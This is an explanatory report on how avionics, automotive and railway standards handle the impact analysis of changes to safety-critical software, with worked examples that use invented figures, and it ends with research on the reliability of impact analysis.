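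The developer still had to verify and document a minor change, and to send the authority a description and justification. Whether a change is classed as major or minor is therefore a poor guide to how many tests it needs. A wide-ranging minor change to the layout of maintenance messages could need more tests than a major change to a single line in a stall warning.

EASA gives more detailed criteria for software. A change counts as major if a failure could have catastrophic, hazardous or major effects and one of these is true:

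- the executable code of Level A or Level B software changes, except where only a parameter varies "within a range already verified";
- the software moves up or down from Level A, B or C;
- the executable code of Level C software changes deeply, for instance when the developer re-engineers it for a new processor.

"Major" refers to severity when it describes a failure effect (one step below hazardous), and to the class of approval when it describes a change. The UK's CAA uses the same criteria, with the same exception, in *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*.

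The exception resembles the FAA's allowance for gains within a band already tested, so raising K from 1.2 to 1.4 does not meet the code criterion if the original tests covered 1.4. The exception makes sense because tests run before the first approval already provide the evidence for that value.

However, the exception removes only one of the reasons for calling a change major. The same guidance also lists gain adjustments in the flight controls as major if they adversely affect the aircraft's handling. It tells applicants to classify a system change as major where the failure effect is catastrophic or hazardous, and software normally has Level A or B because its failure could have such effects. Read literally, the guidance would make nearly every change to flight-control software major, whatever the range of the original tests. An applicant who thinks this is unreasonable can ask EASA to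 reclassify the change, and EASA wants applicants to consult it when in doubt.

A change that an airworthiness directive makes compulsory counts as major even if it is tiny. EASA can agree to treat a simple one as minor, since the agency is already involved in the problem.

### Parameter data items

K could also be stored outside the program, in what DO-178C calls a parameter data item. This is a set of data, typically a database or configuration table, that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code and that the developer versions separately. The program reads the parameter data item file when it starts, and a developer can replace the file without recompiling.

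Suppose the file holds one gain for each of three flap positions: 1.4 with the flaps up, 1.2 for take-off and 1.1 for landing. *FTP 1034 Rev 3* (2024), an explanatory paper from RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, describes how to check such a file. The file must contain every element that the high-level requirements define and nothing else, so a fourth gain would be an error even if the program did not use it. Each value must be correct, have the attributes that the requirements give it (such as its permitted range), and be consistent with the other values. If the requirements specify that the gain falls as the flaps extend, a file with 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1 for the three positions is inconsistent, even though each value is within its range.

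DO-178C lets the developer verify the file separately from the code if three conditions hold. Testing must have shown that the code correctly handles every file with the defined structure and attributes. The code must also cope safely with files that don't conform, and the developer must be able to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. If these conditions hold, a new set of gains needs only the checks on the file. Otherwise, the developer has to verify the code and the file together.

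The separate category is fairly new. DO-178B had little on such files, so the FAA makes an exception for them when a developer changes older software under the original edition of the standard. If the FAA has already accepted the developer's process for configuration data, the developer may keep using it. Otherwise, the developer must set one up under DO-178C, even if the rest of the software stays with the older edition.

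A neural network's weights, like parameter data, sit in a file that unchanging code reads, but they would not meet the conditions for separate verification. For three gains with narrow ranges, a developer can test the code against every sort of permitted file. For a million weights, "every file with the right structure" means every network of that shape, including those that would steer an aircraft off the runway. The developer would therefore have to verify the code and the weights together, and repeat most of that work for each new set of weights.

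### The system, the shared computer and the aircraft

The developer of a whole aircraft system also has to analyze changes, and the four categories in the aircraft-systems guideline ARP4754B, described earlier, are meant for that analysis. They apply to pumps, wiring and displays as well as to software. If an engineer fits a faster elevator motor, the motor is new, its mounting may be modified, and the flight-control software is affected because its gains suited the slower motor. The software developer may then have a lot to verify even though nobody has proposed changing the software.

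Existing evidence for an unaffected element remains valid. An affected element keeps its design, but the developer must show that it still meets its requirements in the changed system. A modified element needs new evidence for the modification, and a new element needs evidence for everything. The system analysis also determines the assurance level for each item, so a change in one system can bring the software in another under the upgrade rules of section 12.1.

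Many modern aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which one computer runs programs from several suppliers in separate partitions. RTCA's DO-297 (2005) provides guidance for this arrangement, and the FAA circular AC 20-170 explains how to use it. DO-297 lets an authority accept the pieces in stages: the computer with its operating system, then each application, then the combination, and finally the installation on the aircraft. It treats a change to one piece as a separate task. If a supplier changes one application, the others can keep their acceptance provided that the partitions still isolate them and the changed application stays within its allotted memory and time.

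A larger allotment has wider effects, because lengthening one time window in the configuration table usually means shortening or moving another. A supplier who needs 2 more milliseconds may cause work for suppliers whose programs have nothing to do with the change. The same can happen when a maker gradually uses up the shared computer's spare capacity through a series of small changes, the last of which is expensive.

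The aircraft itself is subject to a separate changed-product rule (point 21.A.101 in Europe and section 21.101 in the United States), which determines which edition of the airworthiness regulations applies. Regulations become stricter over time, and manufacturers keep building and altering decades-old designs. By default, a changed aircraft must meet the regulations in force on the date of the application for the change. The applicant may use earlier ones if the change is not "significant", if the area in question is not affected by the change, or if meeting the latest rules would be impractical or would add little to safety.

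A change is usually significant if it doesn't retain the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Replacing a whole cockpit of separate mechanical instruments with integrated electronic displays is generally significant, while correcting a control formula generally isn't. The EASA guidance on the rule gives examples of typical changes for each class of product, from small aeroplanes to propellers.

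This rule is independent of the choice of DO-178 edition, so an aircraft may keep its 1990s airworthiness regulations while its developer upgrades the software process to DO-178C. Under the rule, EASA also keeps an application for a change to a large aeroplane open for only five years. If approval takes longer, the applicant must either apply again under the regulations in force on the new date or obtain an extension, which also moves the reference date forward. Slow verification can therefore bring newer regulations into a project that began under older ones.

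### One change through the whole route

The filter in M3 illustrates this, again with invented figures. Suppose an authority approved the flight-control program at Level A under DO-178B in 2008, and airlines now report that the elevators tremble. The aircraft type stays the same.

The developer begins with the service history. The trembling has led to one open problem report, which the developer plans to resolve with the filter, and no airworthiness directive. Audits have found no faults in the development process. The program already has the Level A it needs.

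The developer uses the FAA's ten old headings as a checklist for the impact analysis, though they are no longer required. As before, traceability and data flow lead to M3's own tests and to M5 and M6, the two modules that read its command. They account for two of the program's 16 interfaces. The eight stored readings need only 32 bytes of memory. The compiler, data buses and partitions do not change.

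The difficulty is timing, because M3 and M8 together now need 11 milliseconds and their slice is only 10. The developer could ask for a longer slice, but that would take time from other programs on the computer. Instead, the developer splits each of M8's fault records in half and writes the halves in successive cycles. This cuts M8's time from 5 milliseconds to 3 and brings the total down to 9, which leaves 10 per cent of the slice spare.

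This repair changes M8 from affected but unmodified to modified, so the developer must add its three tests of the records' contents to the list, which already includes its four timing tests. The total rises from 22 to 25 of the 60 tests. A power cut between the two cycles could now leave half a record, so the developer writes a new test for that. Under maintenance requirements, the developer checks whether any compulsory inspection relies on these records and finds that none does.

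Operational characteristics need the most work. Suppose M3 takes a sensor reading every 20 milliseconds. The eight readings it averages are between 0 and 140 milliseconds old, so the average lags the aircraft's current state by about 70 milliseconds. A delay that long in the pitch control can make an aircraft harder to fly precisely, and testing M3 alone can't show whether pilots will notice. The developer therefore adds simulator sessions and, if those leave doubt, test flights.

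The old compiler and test equipment still work, so the developer qualifies no new tools. The DO-178B plans are also in good order, the filter uses none of the newer techniques, and the developer does not want to claim DO-178C, so the change can go ahead under DO-178B, the 1992 edition.

In Europe, the change is major because it alters the executable code of Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and adds a new filter rather than adjusting an existing parameter. Its effect on handling alone would probably make it major. The authority therefore reviews the developer's plan before the main work and the results afterwards. Under the changed-product rule, the change is not significant, so the aircraft keeps its original certification basis.

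Engineers then use the list to guide verification. They review the new code and design, run the 25 existing tests with corrected timing figures, and run the new tests of the filter's start-up and the divided records. They measure structural coverage again for M3 and M8, up to modified condition/decision coverage, as the software level requires. They keep the old measurements for M5 and M6, whose code is identical. They also check the coupling between M3 and its two readers, and keep the 2008 results for the other 35 module tests.

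Those 35 tests may be the smaller or larger part of the saving, depending on the results of the simulator sessions. If pilots find the delay acceptable, the campaign might take weeks. If they don't, the developer will shorten the filter to four readings, cutting the delay to 30 milliseconds, and repeat M3's part of the analysis. Finally, the developer summarises the analysis in the accomplishment summary and lists the new, modified and reused records in the configuration index, the document that identifies the approved version. That version becomes the baseline for the next change.

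## How does ISO 26262 handle a change to vehicle software?

ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis at the start of a project that builds on an existing system, and again for every later change request. The analysis resembles the avionics one, but no authority has to approve the result. According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, ISO 26262 is not a regulation, and a carmaker can get type approval (the authority's permission to sell a model) without it. Suppliers of vehicle electronics follow it because most of their contracts require it. Carmakers follow it because German law makes them pay compensation for damage if they can't prove that they used state-of-the-art methods. The industry has no scheme for qualifying the assessors who judge the safety case, and relies on their experience and reputation.

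ZVEI illustrates the rules with a steering-column lock, which pushes a bolt into the steering column after the driver parks. If it did so at speed, the driver could not steer, so its software has the strictest level, ASIL D. The lock receives the car's speed over the network from another control unit (a small computer in the car), and a false reading of zero could engage it while the car is moving. ZVEI proposes accepting a zero only if the message passes a checksum and a sequence check that detects lost or repeated messages.

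Suppose, with invented figures, that a speed message arrives every 20 milliseconds. When the speed module receives a valid reading of zero, it sends the locking module a standstill signal. It withdraws the signal if more than N messages in a row are missing or corrupted, where N is a setting, currently 0. The locking module's design assumes that the signal is never based on a speed reading more than 50 milliseconds old. If messages arrive every P milliseconds, the reading can be up to (N + 1) × P milliseconds old, which is currently 20.

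### Starting from an existing system

Part 2 of the standard, on safety management, contains the rules for starting a project. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* added headings to these rules for "impact analysis at the item level" and "reuse of an existing element". An item, such as the lock, is a system or combination of systems that provides a function in the vehicle. An element, such as the speed module, is any part of an item.

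Developers first decide whether the item is a new development, in which case the whole standard applies. If it isn't, they compare it with its predecessor. Applied FuSa's *Impact Analysis* (2025), a podcast for functional-safety engineers, describes three kinds of difference:

- changed requirements, such as a new safe state or a different limit on how long a fault may last;
- a revised design, for instance because a chip maker has replaced the old microcontroller with a new generation;
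- a new environment, such as a sensor in a different position, a wider temperature range, or a motorway function that drivers may now use in towns.

For each difference, developers work out how it affects safety and which safety activities it requires. For every element they want to reuse, even an unedited one, they check whether its surroundings have changed, whether it still meets its safety requirements, which activities are still necessary (including rechecking old assumptions), and whether its documentation is good enough for the new project. If they conclude that nothing needs to change, they include the analysis in the safety case as the evidence for that conclusion.

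The developer may then leave out some of the work that a new development would need, often safety analyses and verification of unchanged elements. ISO calls this tailoring. Systems already in production or under development when the 2018 edition was published are exempt from that edition, but developers who alter a system released before it must follow a safety lifecycle tailored to the alteration.

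Suppose the carmaker puts the lock, with identical software, into a new model whose network sends speed messages every 30 milliseconds instead of 20. The speed reading can now be 30 milliseconds old, which is still under the 50-millisecond limit. The code can stay as it is, but the developers have to correct the interface description and the timing figures in the safety analysis, and repeat the timing tests at the new interval. Comparing the code alone would not reveal any of this work.

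### What a change request must contain

Once the project is under way, change management follows ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which divides it into planning, change requests, analysis, evaluation, and implementation with documentation. Planning covers the documents, models, code and test results that the standard requires, which ISO calls work products. Developers must be able to identify and reproduce each version of a work product and trace the differences between versions, according to an article on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry.

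Each request needs a unique identifier, a date, the reason for the change, an exact description of it, and the configuration it starts from. Developers then carry out an impact analysis that covers:

- the type of change, such as correcting an error or adding a feature;
- the work products to change and the others affected;
- the other companies involved, if several share the development;
- the possible effect on functional safety;
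- the schedule for making and verifying the change.

The item about other companies matters because one supplier may write the lock software while another supplies the unit that sends the speed.

Authorised people then accept, reject or postpone the request. They typically include the project manager, the safety manager, someone responsible for quality assurance and the developers involved. All of them may work for the company that wants the change, and the project manager has a deadline to meet. As a check on their decision, the standard requires the company to update the functional safety assessment and the relevant independent reviews before release if the change affects a safety-related function.

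SemiWiki also describes how Synopsys, which sells chip designs, applies these rules. For each request, the company works out which features and customers the change will affect, what made it necessary, and whether it alters the conditions under which customers may use the design. In SemiWiki's account, the company decides whether to accept, reject or delay the change after implementation and verification. ISO 26262 places the evaluation before implementation, so less work is wasted when a bad request is rejected.

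### What the developers reopen

Suppose some drivers report that the lock sometimes fails to engage. Engineers find that a single corrupted message is enough to withdraw the standstill signal, and they request a change of N from 0 to 1. If the request is accepted, the developers return to the earliest development phase that the change affects and repeat the necessary work from there.

| Work product | What the developers do |
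|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep it, since a lock that engages at speed is as dangerous as before |
| Speed module's requirement | Allow one bad message |
| Software safety analysis | Reconsider how the module could report a standstill while the car moves |
| Speed module's tests | Repeat them, and add cases with one and two bad messages in a row |
| Locking module's tests | Keep the old results only if the 50-millisecond limit still holds |
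| Safety case | Replace the old test evidence and check the claims that rely on it |
| Safety assessment | Update it before release |

Tools can do some of this sorting. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) formalises an algorithm for safety cases drawn as diagrams of claims and evidence. The algorithm takes models of the old and new systems, a list of added, modified or deleted elements, and the trace links between the system and the safety case. It labels each part of the safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". In the example, the old test results would need revising, while the claim that the lock never engages in a moving car would need rechecking. The paper also includes a correctness proof for a version that handles a whole product family at once. Such a proof can't show that the trace links are complete, so engineers still have to check those.

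### Calibration data

A developer can change N without changing the program if N is stored as calibration data. In Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, calibration data means values that engineers load after building the program, such as an engine's idling speed. Configuration data controls the build itself, for example by selecting which features to include. Calibration data lets a carmaker use one program in several car models, much as a parameter data item does in avionics.

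For each calibration value, developers must specify its purpose, unit, valid range and known dependencies on other data. Values that can affect a safety requirement need the same rigour as the software that reads them, so N falls under ASIL D. The software must also detect accidental changes to the stored values. The standard's suggested methods are plausibility checks, comparison with a second stored copy, and error-detecting codes.

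If the developers tested the module with N at 0 and at 1, and recorded that N depends on the interval between messages, they can switch between the two values with little new testing.

| N | Oldest reading with messages every 20 ms | Oldest reading with messages every 30 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| 1 | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| 2 | 60 ms | 90 ms |

With a limit of 50 milliseconds, only the older car can use N = 1. A specification that gave the valid range simply as "0 to 1" would be correct for the older car but dangerous in the newer one, although both run the same program. A neural network's weights may also reach the car as data, but ISO covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

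### Freedom from interference

A control unit often runs safety-related software beside software with no safety role, such as a program for the cabin lights. Developers can write the lighting program under an ordinary quality process, which ISO 26262 calls QM, if they show that it can't disturb the lock. The standard calls this freedom from interference, and defines it as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, a fault in one element makes another fail.

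ZVEI describes interference through memory, timing and communication, and gives protective measures for each.

- Memory: a hardware unit can block the lighting program from writing to the lock's memory. ASIL C and D typically require this. A cheaper method is to store each important value twice, with every bit reversed in the second copy, and compare the two.
- Timing: a watchdog is a timer that the software must reset on schedule, and it raises an alarm if the software is late. Developers can also have the unit check that the steps of a program run in the right order and on time.
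- Communication: a checksum reveals corrupted data, and a plausibility check can catch wrong values. For example, a speed of 0 km/h is not plausible 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100.

The protection itself has to meet the highest ASIL in the control unit. As with avionics partitions, a new lighting program shouldn't require retesting the lock as long as the protection works.

The other option is to develop everything in the unit to the highest level. This avoids the barrier's complexity and processor time, and ZVEI says that developers then don't, in principle, have to examine freedom from interference. But software developed to ASIL D can still contain errors, and without a barrier these can spread. A barrier therefore makes later changes cheaper, especially if the lighting program changes often. Adding one to older software may be expensive, because safety-related and other functions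 are often tightly coupled.

A barrier of this kind is less useful for the change to N. ISO 26262 doesn't require developers to protect elements of the same ASIL from one another, and the speed and locking modules are both ASIL D. Even if a barrier separated them, the standstill signal would have to cross it. Memory protection stops other programs from overwriting the signal, but it can't detect that the signal is based on an old speed reading.

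### Containing a change with a contract

Engineers can contain this kind of effect with a contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The speed module guarantees that its reading is no more than 50 milliseconds old, and the locking module assumes that it is.

The method of Oertel and Rettberg, described earlier, also relies on the idea that a change stops spreading where the changed component still meets its requirement. Engineers determine whether a change spreads through four kinds of check, most of which ISO 26262 already calls for. They check that the detailed requirements together still imply the overall one, that each component's interface matches its implementation, that each requirement fits the interface of its component, and that the implementation does what the requirement says. They usually make the last check by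 testing.

If N rises to 1 in the older car, the speed module's tests become suspect and the engineers repeat them. The oldest reading is now 40 milliseconds old, within the guaranteed 50 milliseconds, so the tests pass. The guarantee has not changed, so the engineers can stop there and keep the locking module's results.

If the engineers had chosen N = 2, the reading could have been 60 milliseconds old and the test would have failed. They could then have returned to N = 1, or raised the guarantee to 60 milliseconds and repeated the checks on the locking module and the whole lock. They could also have dropped the request and gone back to the last baseline.

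The method can mislead engineers in two ways. One is that contradictory requirements can pass the check on the overall requirement. Suppose one requirement says that the standstill signal must last for 60 milliseconds without a valid message, and another says that it must end after 50. No behaviour satisfies both, so the set of allowed behaviours is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the check succeeds even though nobody can build such a lock. Oertel and Rettberg therefore require a separate check for consistency between the requirements.

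A weak test can also make a change look contained when it isn't. Oertel and Rettberg assume that every verification activity is accurate and leave the effect of unreliable ones to future work. They also leave for later splitting each requirement into an assumption and a promise, which they expect to confine changes further.

### Updates after the sale

When a carmaker sends new software to cars already on the road, type approval matters as well as safety. ISO 26262 concerns whether the changed lock is still safe, while type approval concerns whether the changed car still matches what the authority approved. UN Regulation No. 156 governs type approval for software updates in countries that apply it. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles that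 permit software updates (UN Economic Commission for Europe, *UN Regulation No. 156*, 2021).

The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of documented processes that the authority audits. The rules cover updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, according to itemis, an engineering-software company. For every update, the manufacturer must first assess whether it affects the existing type approval or requires an extension of it. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

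An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software of one approved system to that system's approval. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the number for steering software begins with "RX79" because steering comes under UN Regulation No. 79, and a second part identifies the version. An update that affects what the authority approved needs a new number, so an inspector can compare the number in a car with the one in the approval.

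For the steering-column lock, the manufacturer would look up the approval under the rules on anti-theft devices and check whether N = 1 alters anything the approval covers. The manufacturer must also identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration. This matters because N = 1 is safe in the older model but would break the contract in the newer one, so sending the update to the wrong cars could be dangerous even if it had passed every test on the older model.

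The regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to restore the previous software if an installation fails or stops halfway, according to UL. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard for update processes.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an August 2025 proposal to amend the rules on the identification number. A related working paper, also listed there, interprets the amendments for cars already registered. If an update involves assessing an approval under some regulation, that approval needs its own identification number, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned. Once the UN's vehicle forum adopts an amendment, it enters into force unless enough countries object within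 six months (European Commission, 2025).

### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. Work on a new Part 2 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's catalogue entry for the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which contains the change-management rules, lists a 12-week ballot starting on 14 October 2026, so voting would run into January 2027. The ballot on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guidelines to the standard, has the same start date.

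UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) predicted publication some time in 2027, which still fits these dates. The scope of the draft Part 8 includes change management and alterations to existing systems, as the 2018 scope does. The scope statement doesn't show whether the detailed requirements will change, so a project that starts now should expect to compare its change process with the new text during development.

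## How do railway standards handle a software change?

A European railway supplier that changes software has to follow CENELEC's standard EN 50716 for the software and an EU regulation on risk assessment for the effect of the change on the railway.

An interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train routes at a station or junction, shows how both work. Before it lets a signal turn green, it checks that the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) are locked in position and that no conflicting route is set. If a signaller cancels a route, the signal turns red, but an approaching train may be too close to stop. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked for, say, another 90 seconds. By then, any train that could not stop has passed the signal, and track equipment detects it and keeps the points locked.

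### One standard in place of two

EN 50716 replaces EN 50128 (2011), for control and signalling software, and EN 50657 (2017), for software on board trains. CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, approved it on 30 October 2023. Its national members have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. According to the Slovak edition, Slovakia's standards office cancels its versions of both old standards from that day.

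Withdrawing the two older standards doesn't reopen approvals already given under them. Software developed under any version of them may count as compliant, and suppliers can keep using it in new projects. The whole of EN 50716 applies to an existing system only if its supplier makes a major modification. For a minor change, only clause 9.2, on maintenance, applies, although CENELEC advises following the rest too.

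A lot therefore depends on whether a change is "major", a term that CENELEC's list of definitions does not include. The supplier decides this before starting work, records the reasons and submits them to the validator. From SIL 1 upwards, the decision also goes to the independent assessor, whose evaluation becomes part of the assessment report. This check is important because a supplier saves a lot of work by calling a change minor.

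### The change record and the return to an earlier phase

Suppose the supplier finds that restarting the interlocking's computer during the 90 seconds makes the software lose the countdown and release the points at once. CENELEC requires a safety impact analysis for every reported problem, and measures proportionate to the risk while engineers work on a correction. Here the railway could tell signallers to wait two minutes after any restart before setting a new route.

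Each maintenance activity needs a software change record, which contains:

- the change request, with the software version, the nature of the fault and the source of the request;
- an analysis of the effects on the whole system, including hardware, people and the environment;
- a detailed specification of the change;
- the revalidation, regression testing and re-assessment that the integrity level requires.

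In the example, the countdown must survive a loss of power, so the computer needs memory that keeps its contents when switched off. Signallers will also notice that points stay locked after a restart, and their instructions must explain why. An analysis of the code alone could miss both effects.

Clause 6.6, on change control, requires every change to go back to an appropriate development phase and through all later phases. If the requirements already specified that the lock must survive a restart, the programmers made the mistake, and work can resume at the design or coding of the timer component. If the requirements didn't cover restarts, the supplier has to revise them first, then the design, code and tests.

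The impact analysis must state which verification, validation and assessment to repeat. CENELEC gives three options: re-verify only the changed components, all the affected components, or the complete system. The choice depends on how many components the change affects, how critical they are and what kind of change it is. If one of the interlocking's 50 components changes and two others read the countdown, the options cover one, three or 50 components. The first option lets the supplier skip components it knows are affected, which DO-178C does not allow in avionics, and it would be hard to defend for a fault that can move points in front of a train.

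CENELEC makes impact analysis mandatory as a maintenance technique at SIL 3 and 4, highly recommends it at SIL 1 and 2, and recommends it for Basic Integrity. A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative in writing.

Two further rules deal with weaknesses of impact analysis. If a supplier can't adequately trace a requirement or a piece of design or code, it has to show that the item has no bearing on the safety or integrity of the system. Engineers therefore can't treat a missing link as a sign that nothing depends on the item, as they otherwise might. The analysis must also consider the cumulative effect of several changes, which CENELEC notes may require a complete retest even if no single change does. To make this possible, each software item has a maintenance record, started before its first release, that refers to every change record and includes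 the test data and version history.

### What the validator and the assessor can do

The validator must authorise every release and can require further audits, reviews, analyses and tests, or carry them out personally. Revalidation after a change must be as independent as the original validation, so a supplier can't assign it to the programmer who made the change.

The assessor can see all the project's documents, attend tests and ask for more verification. The assessor must also agree to the scope and contents of the validation plan, and so has a say in how much work the supplier repeats.

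If another assessor has already assessed the software, the new assessor only has to check that it suits its new use and surroundings, and that the earlier assessment found an integrity level at least as high as the one now required. A supplier can therefore sell the same interlocking software to several railways without a full assessment each time.

### Generic software and the data for one station

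Suppliers can reuse interlocking software in this way because they separate the program from the data that describe each station. CENELEC calls the program generic software, which a supplier can use in many installations by changing only the data. These application data consist of parameter values, such as the 90 seconds, and descriptions of external objects, such as each signal's identity, type and location. Trains also use application data, for example to set how long a warning sounds before a door closes.

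If only the application data change, the supplier leaves the generic software as it is and follows clause 8. A plan, which can cover a whole class of installations, sets out how engineers prepare and check the data. They must show that the data are complete, correct, consistent and compatible with the generic software, and stay within its application conditions (the limits on its use). Functional testing is mandatory at every safety integrity level (SIL). For SIL 3 and 4, one approved combination of techniques adds checklists, formal design reviews and specification in tables. The supplier can instead verify the tools that produce the data, which may be worthwhile for a company that equips many stations.

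Engineers may first test the data with the software and hardware in a factory. They then install everything at the station, test it there as a complete system and put it into service. At SIL 1 and above, an assessor examines the process that produced the data.

Suppose that the railway wants to shorten the 90 seconds to 60, because signallers lose time whenever they cancel a route. The delay must be at least as long as the slowest possible stop,

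T = r + v / a,

where r is the time that the driver and brakes take to react, v is the train's speed and a is its braking rate. A train that can't stop before the signal will pass it within that time. With r at 8 seconds, a passenger train at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 52 seconds. A freight train at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.4 needs 50. Both are within the new limit. At another station, where the same freight trains run at 80 km/h, the figure would be 64 seconds, and the new setting would be dangerous. A test that the interlocking counts to 60 would pass at both stations, so the engineers also have to check the value against the trains that use each one.

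The lighter procedure applies only to data. If a railway wants a shorter delay when the train is already standing at a platform, it has to add a rule about how the interlocking responds to its inputs. CENELEC calls such rules application software and holds them to the same requirements as any other program. It advises against machine learning from SIL 1 upwards, so suppliers should rarely have to ask whether a neural network's weights count as application data.

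Changes to the generic software have wider consequences, because the data for every station depend on it. The supplier may install a new version only after establishing that it is compatible with the existing data, or after revising the data. For example, if the new version reads times in tenths of a second, a stored value of 60 would release the points after 6 seconds, even though nobody had edited the station's file. A supplier with 40 stations has to establish compatibility or revise the data for each one.

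To limit the damage if something goes wrong, the supplier must also be able to trace which version runs at each installation and return to the previous one. The software must carry its own identification so that engineers can confirm they have loaded the right version.

### When a change to the railway is significant

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out the EU's common safety method for risk assessment. The method applies to technical, operational and organisational changes, so it can cover a new timetable rule or a reorganised maintenance department as well as new software. The "proposer" of the change, often the train operator or the company that manages the track, is responsible for applying it.

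Unless a member state has its own notified rule for deciding what is significant, the proposer first asks whether the change affects safety at all. If it doesn't, the formal risk management process is unnecessary. If it does, the proposer judges its significance by six criteria:

1. failure consequence, meaning the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it;
2. novelty, both for the railway sector and for the organisation making the change;
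3. complexity;
4. monitoring, meaning whether the proposer would be unable to observe the change throughout the system's life and intervene;
5. reversibility, meaning whether it would be impossible to go back to the old system;
6. additionality, meaning the combined effect with recent safety-related changes that were not judged significant.

The European Commission attaches no scores or weights to the criteria and leaves it to expert judgement to decide whether a change is significant. If it is not, the proposer only has to keep documents that justify the decision. According to the preamble, the proposer then makes the change under its own safety method.

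For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards and keeps a record of each one, with the measures against it and the organisation that has to manage it. The proposer then has to show that the risks are acceptable, either by following a code of practice, such as an established rule for calculating the delay, by comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or by estimating the frequency and severity of accidents directly. For such estimates, the 2015 amendment defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours.

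An independent assessment body checks how the proposer applied the process, checks the results, and delivers a safety assessment report. The proposer itself then formally accepts the change as safe, based on that report. The body may be an outside company or an independent unit within an organisation, but it normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It is separate from the software assessor under EN 50716, whose role CENELEC warns readers not to confuse with those of other assessors.

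### The shorter delay under the six criteria

| Criterion | Cutting the delay from 90 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| Failure consequence | Serious: points could move in front of a train. Operating rules that discourage signallers from cancelling a route at the last moment are a partial barrier |
| Novelty | Low: the railway already uses 60 seconds at other stations |
| Complexity | Low: one value changes |
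| Monitoring | Good: the interlocking logs every cancelled route |
| Reversibility | Good: engineers can reload the old data |
| Additionality | Depends on what else has changed at the station |

A proposer could reasonably call this change not significant. Its worst case is severe, but so is the worst case of almost any change to an interlocking, and if severity alone made a change significant, the other five criteria would have no effect.

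The last row could reverse the decision. If the railway had also shortened the safety distance beyond the signal that year, and had judged that change not significant either, a train that overran the signal would have less room and the points might unlock sooner. The proposer would have to consider the two changes together, much as the software supplier has to consider cumulative impact.

The supplier must still follow EN 50716 when a change is found "not significant". The engineers have to verify the new data and test them at the station, and the assessor still examines the process. Conversely, raising the speed limit through the station could be a significant change to the railway even if nobody edits the interlocking's program.

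### Avionics, cars and railways compared

| | Avionics | Cars | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the analysis | A change to the software, its tools or hardware, or its use in another aircraft | A new project based on an existing system, or a change request | A reported problem or enhancement; under the EU regulation, any change to the railway |
| Who classifies the change | The company, under an approved procedure or with the authority's agreement | The company; for updates after sale, it also decides whether to go back to the approval authority | The supplier (major or minor), with the assessor's evaluation from SIL 1; the proposer (significant or not) |
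| Which evidence the developer may keep | Results for parts that the change neither modifies nor affects | Results for elements that still meet their requirements in their new surroundings, with adequate documentation | Results for components outside the chosen scope of re-verification; the generic software's evidence if only data change |

The industries differ most in who reviews the classification of a change. An aviation authority can overrule a company that calls a change minor. The railway assessor must evaluate the supplier's decision, but may work for the same company. Under the EU regulation, a proposer that judges a change not significant need not submit that decision to an assessment body. ISO 26262 has no comparable outside check and relies on the company's own assessment before release.

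All three industries give lighter treatment to data that configure a fixed program, but they rely on different evidence. The avionics rules rely on earlier tests of the code. A railway's data set belongs to one station, so engineers can test it on the equipment that will use it. This test is a stronger check on the particular values, but engineers have to repeat it at every station.

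## How reliable is the practice on conventional software?

The rules of all three industries depend on engineers finding every part that a change affects. Researchers have studied how engineers do this, but have seldom measured how often they get it wrong. Accident investigators have documented a few errors in detail, but only for changes that led to accidents. Engineers can make mistakes when they identify the change, trace its effects, or choose which evidence to produce again.

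### Surveys and trials

De la Vara, Borg, Wnuk and Moonen surveyed practitioners about how they work out what a change does to safety evidence (*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, 2016). The 97 valid responses came from 28 countries and covered 16 application domains and 47 safety standards. Respondents had most often done the analysis during development, starting from a change to the system specification, and entirely by hand. Their most frequent complaint was poor tool support. Because the survey relies on practitioners' own accounts, it shows how companies do the analysis but does not measure its accuracy. When engineers work by hand, however, the result depends heavily on what each of them knows about the system.

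Engineers also differ in how they look for affected items. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* is a 2017 interview study at a company whose industrial automation system dates from the 1980s and holds a SIL 2 certificate. Some of the engineers did not find trace links particularly useful for the analysis and preferred to search and browse, or to use whatever method suited them. An assessor who sees a complete set of links therefore can't assume the analyst used them.

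*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk, Regnell and Runeson, 2017) describes ImpRec, a tool meant to help such engineers. When an engineer opens a new problem report, ImpRec searches the company's old reports for ones with similar wording, looks up which requirements, design documents and tests engineers listed as affected at the time, and suggests the most prominent ones.

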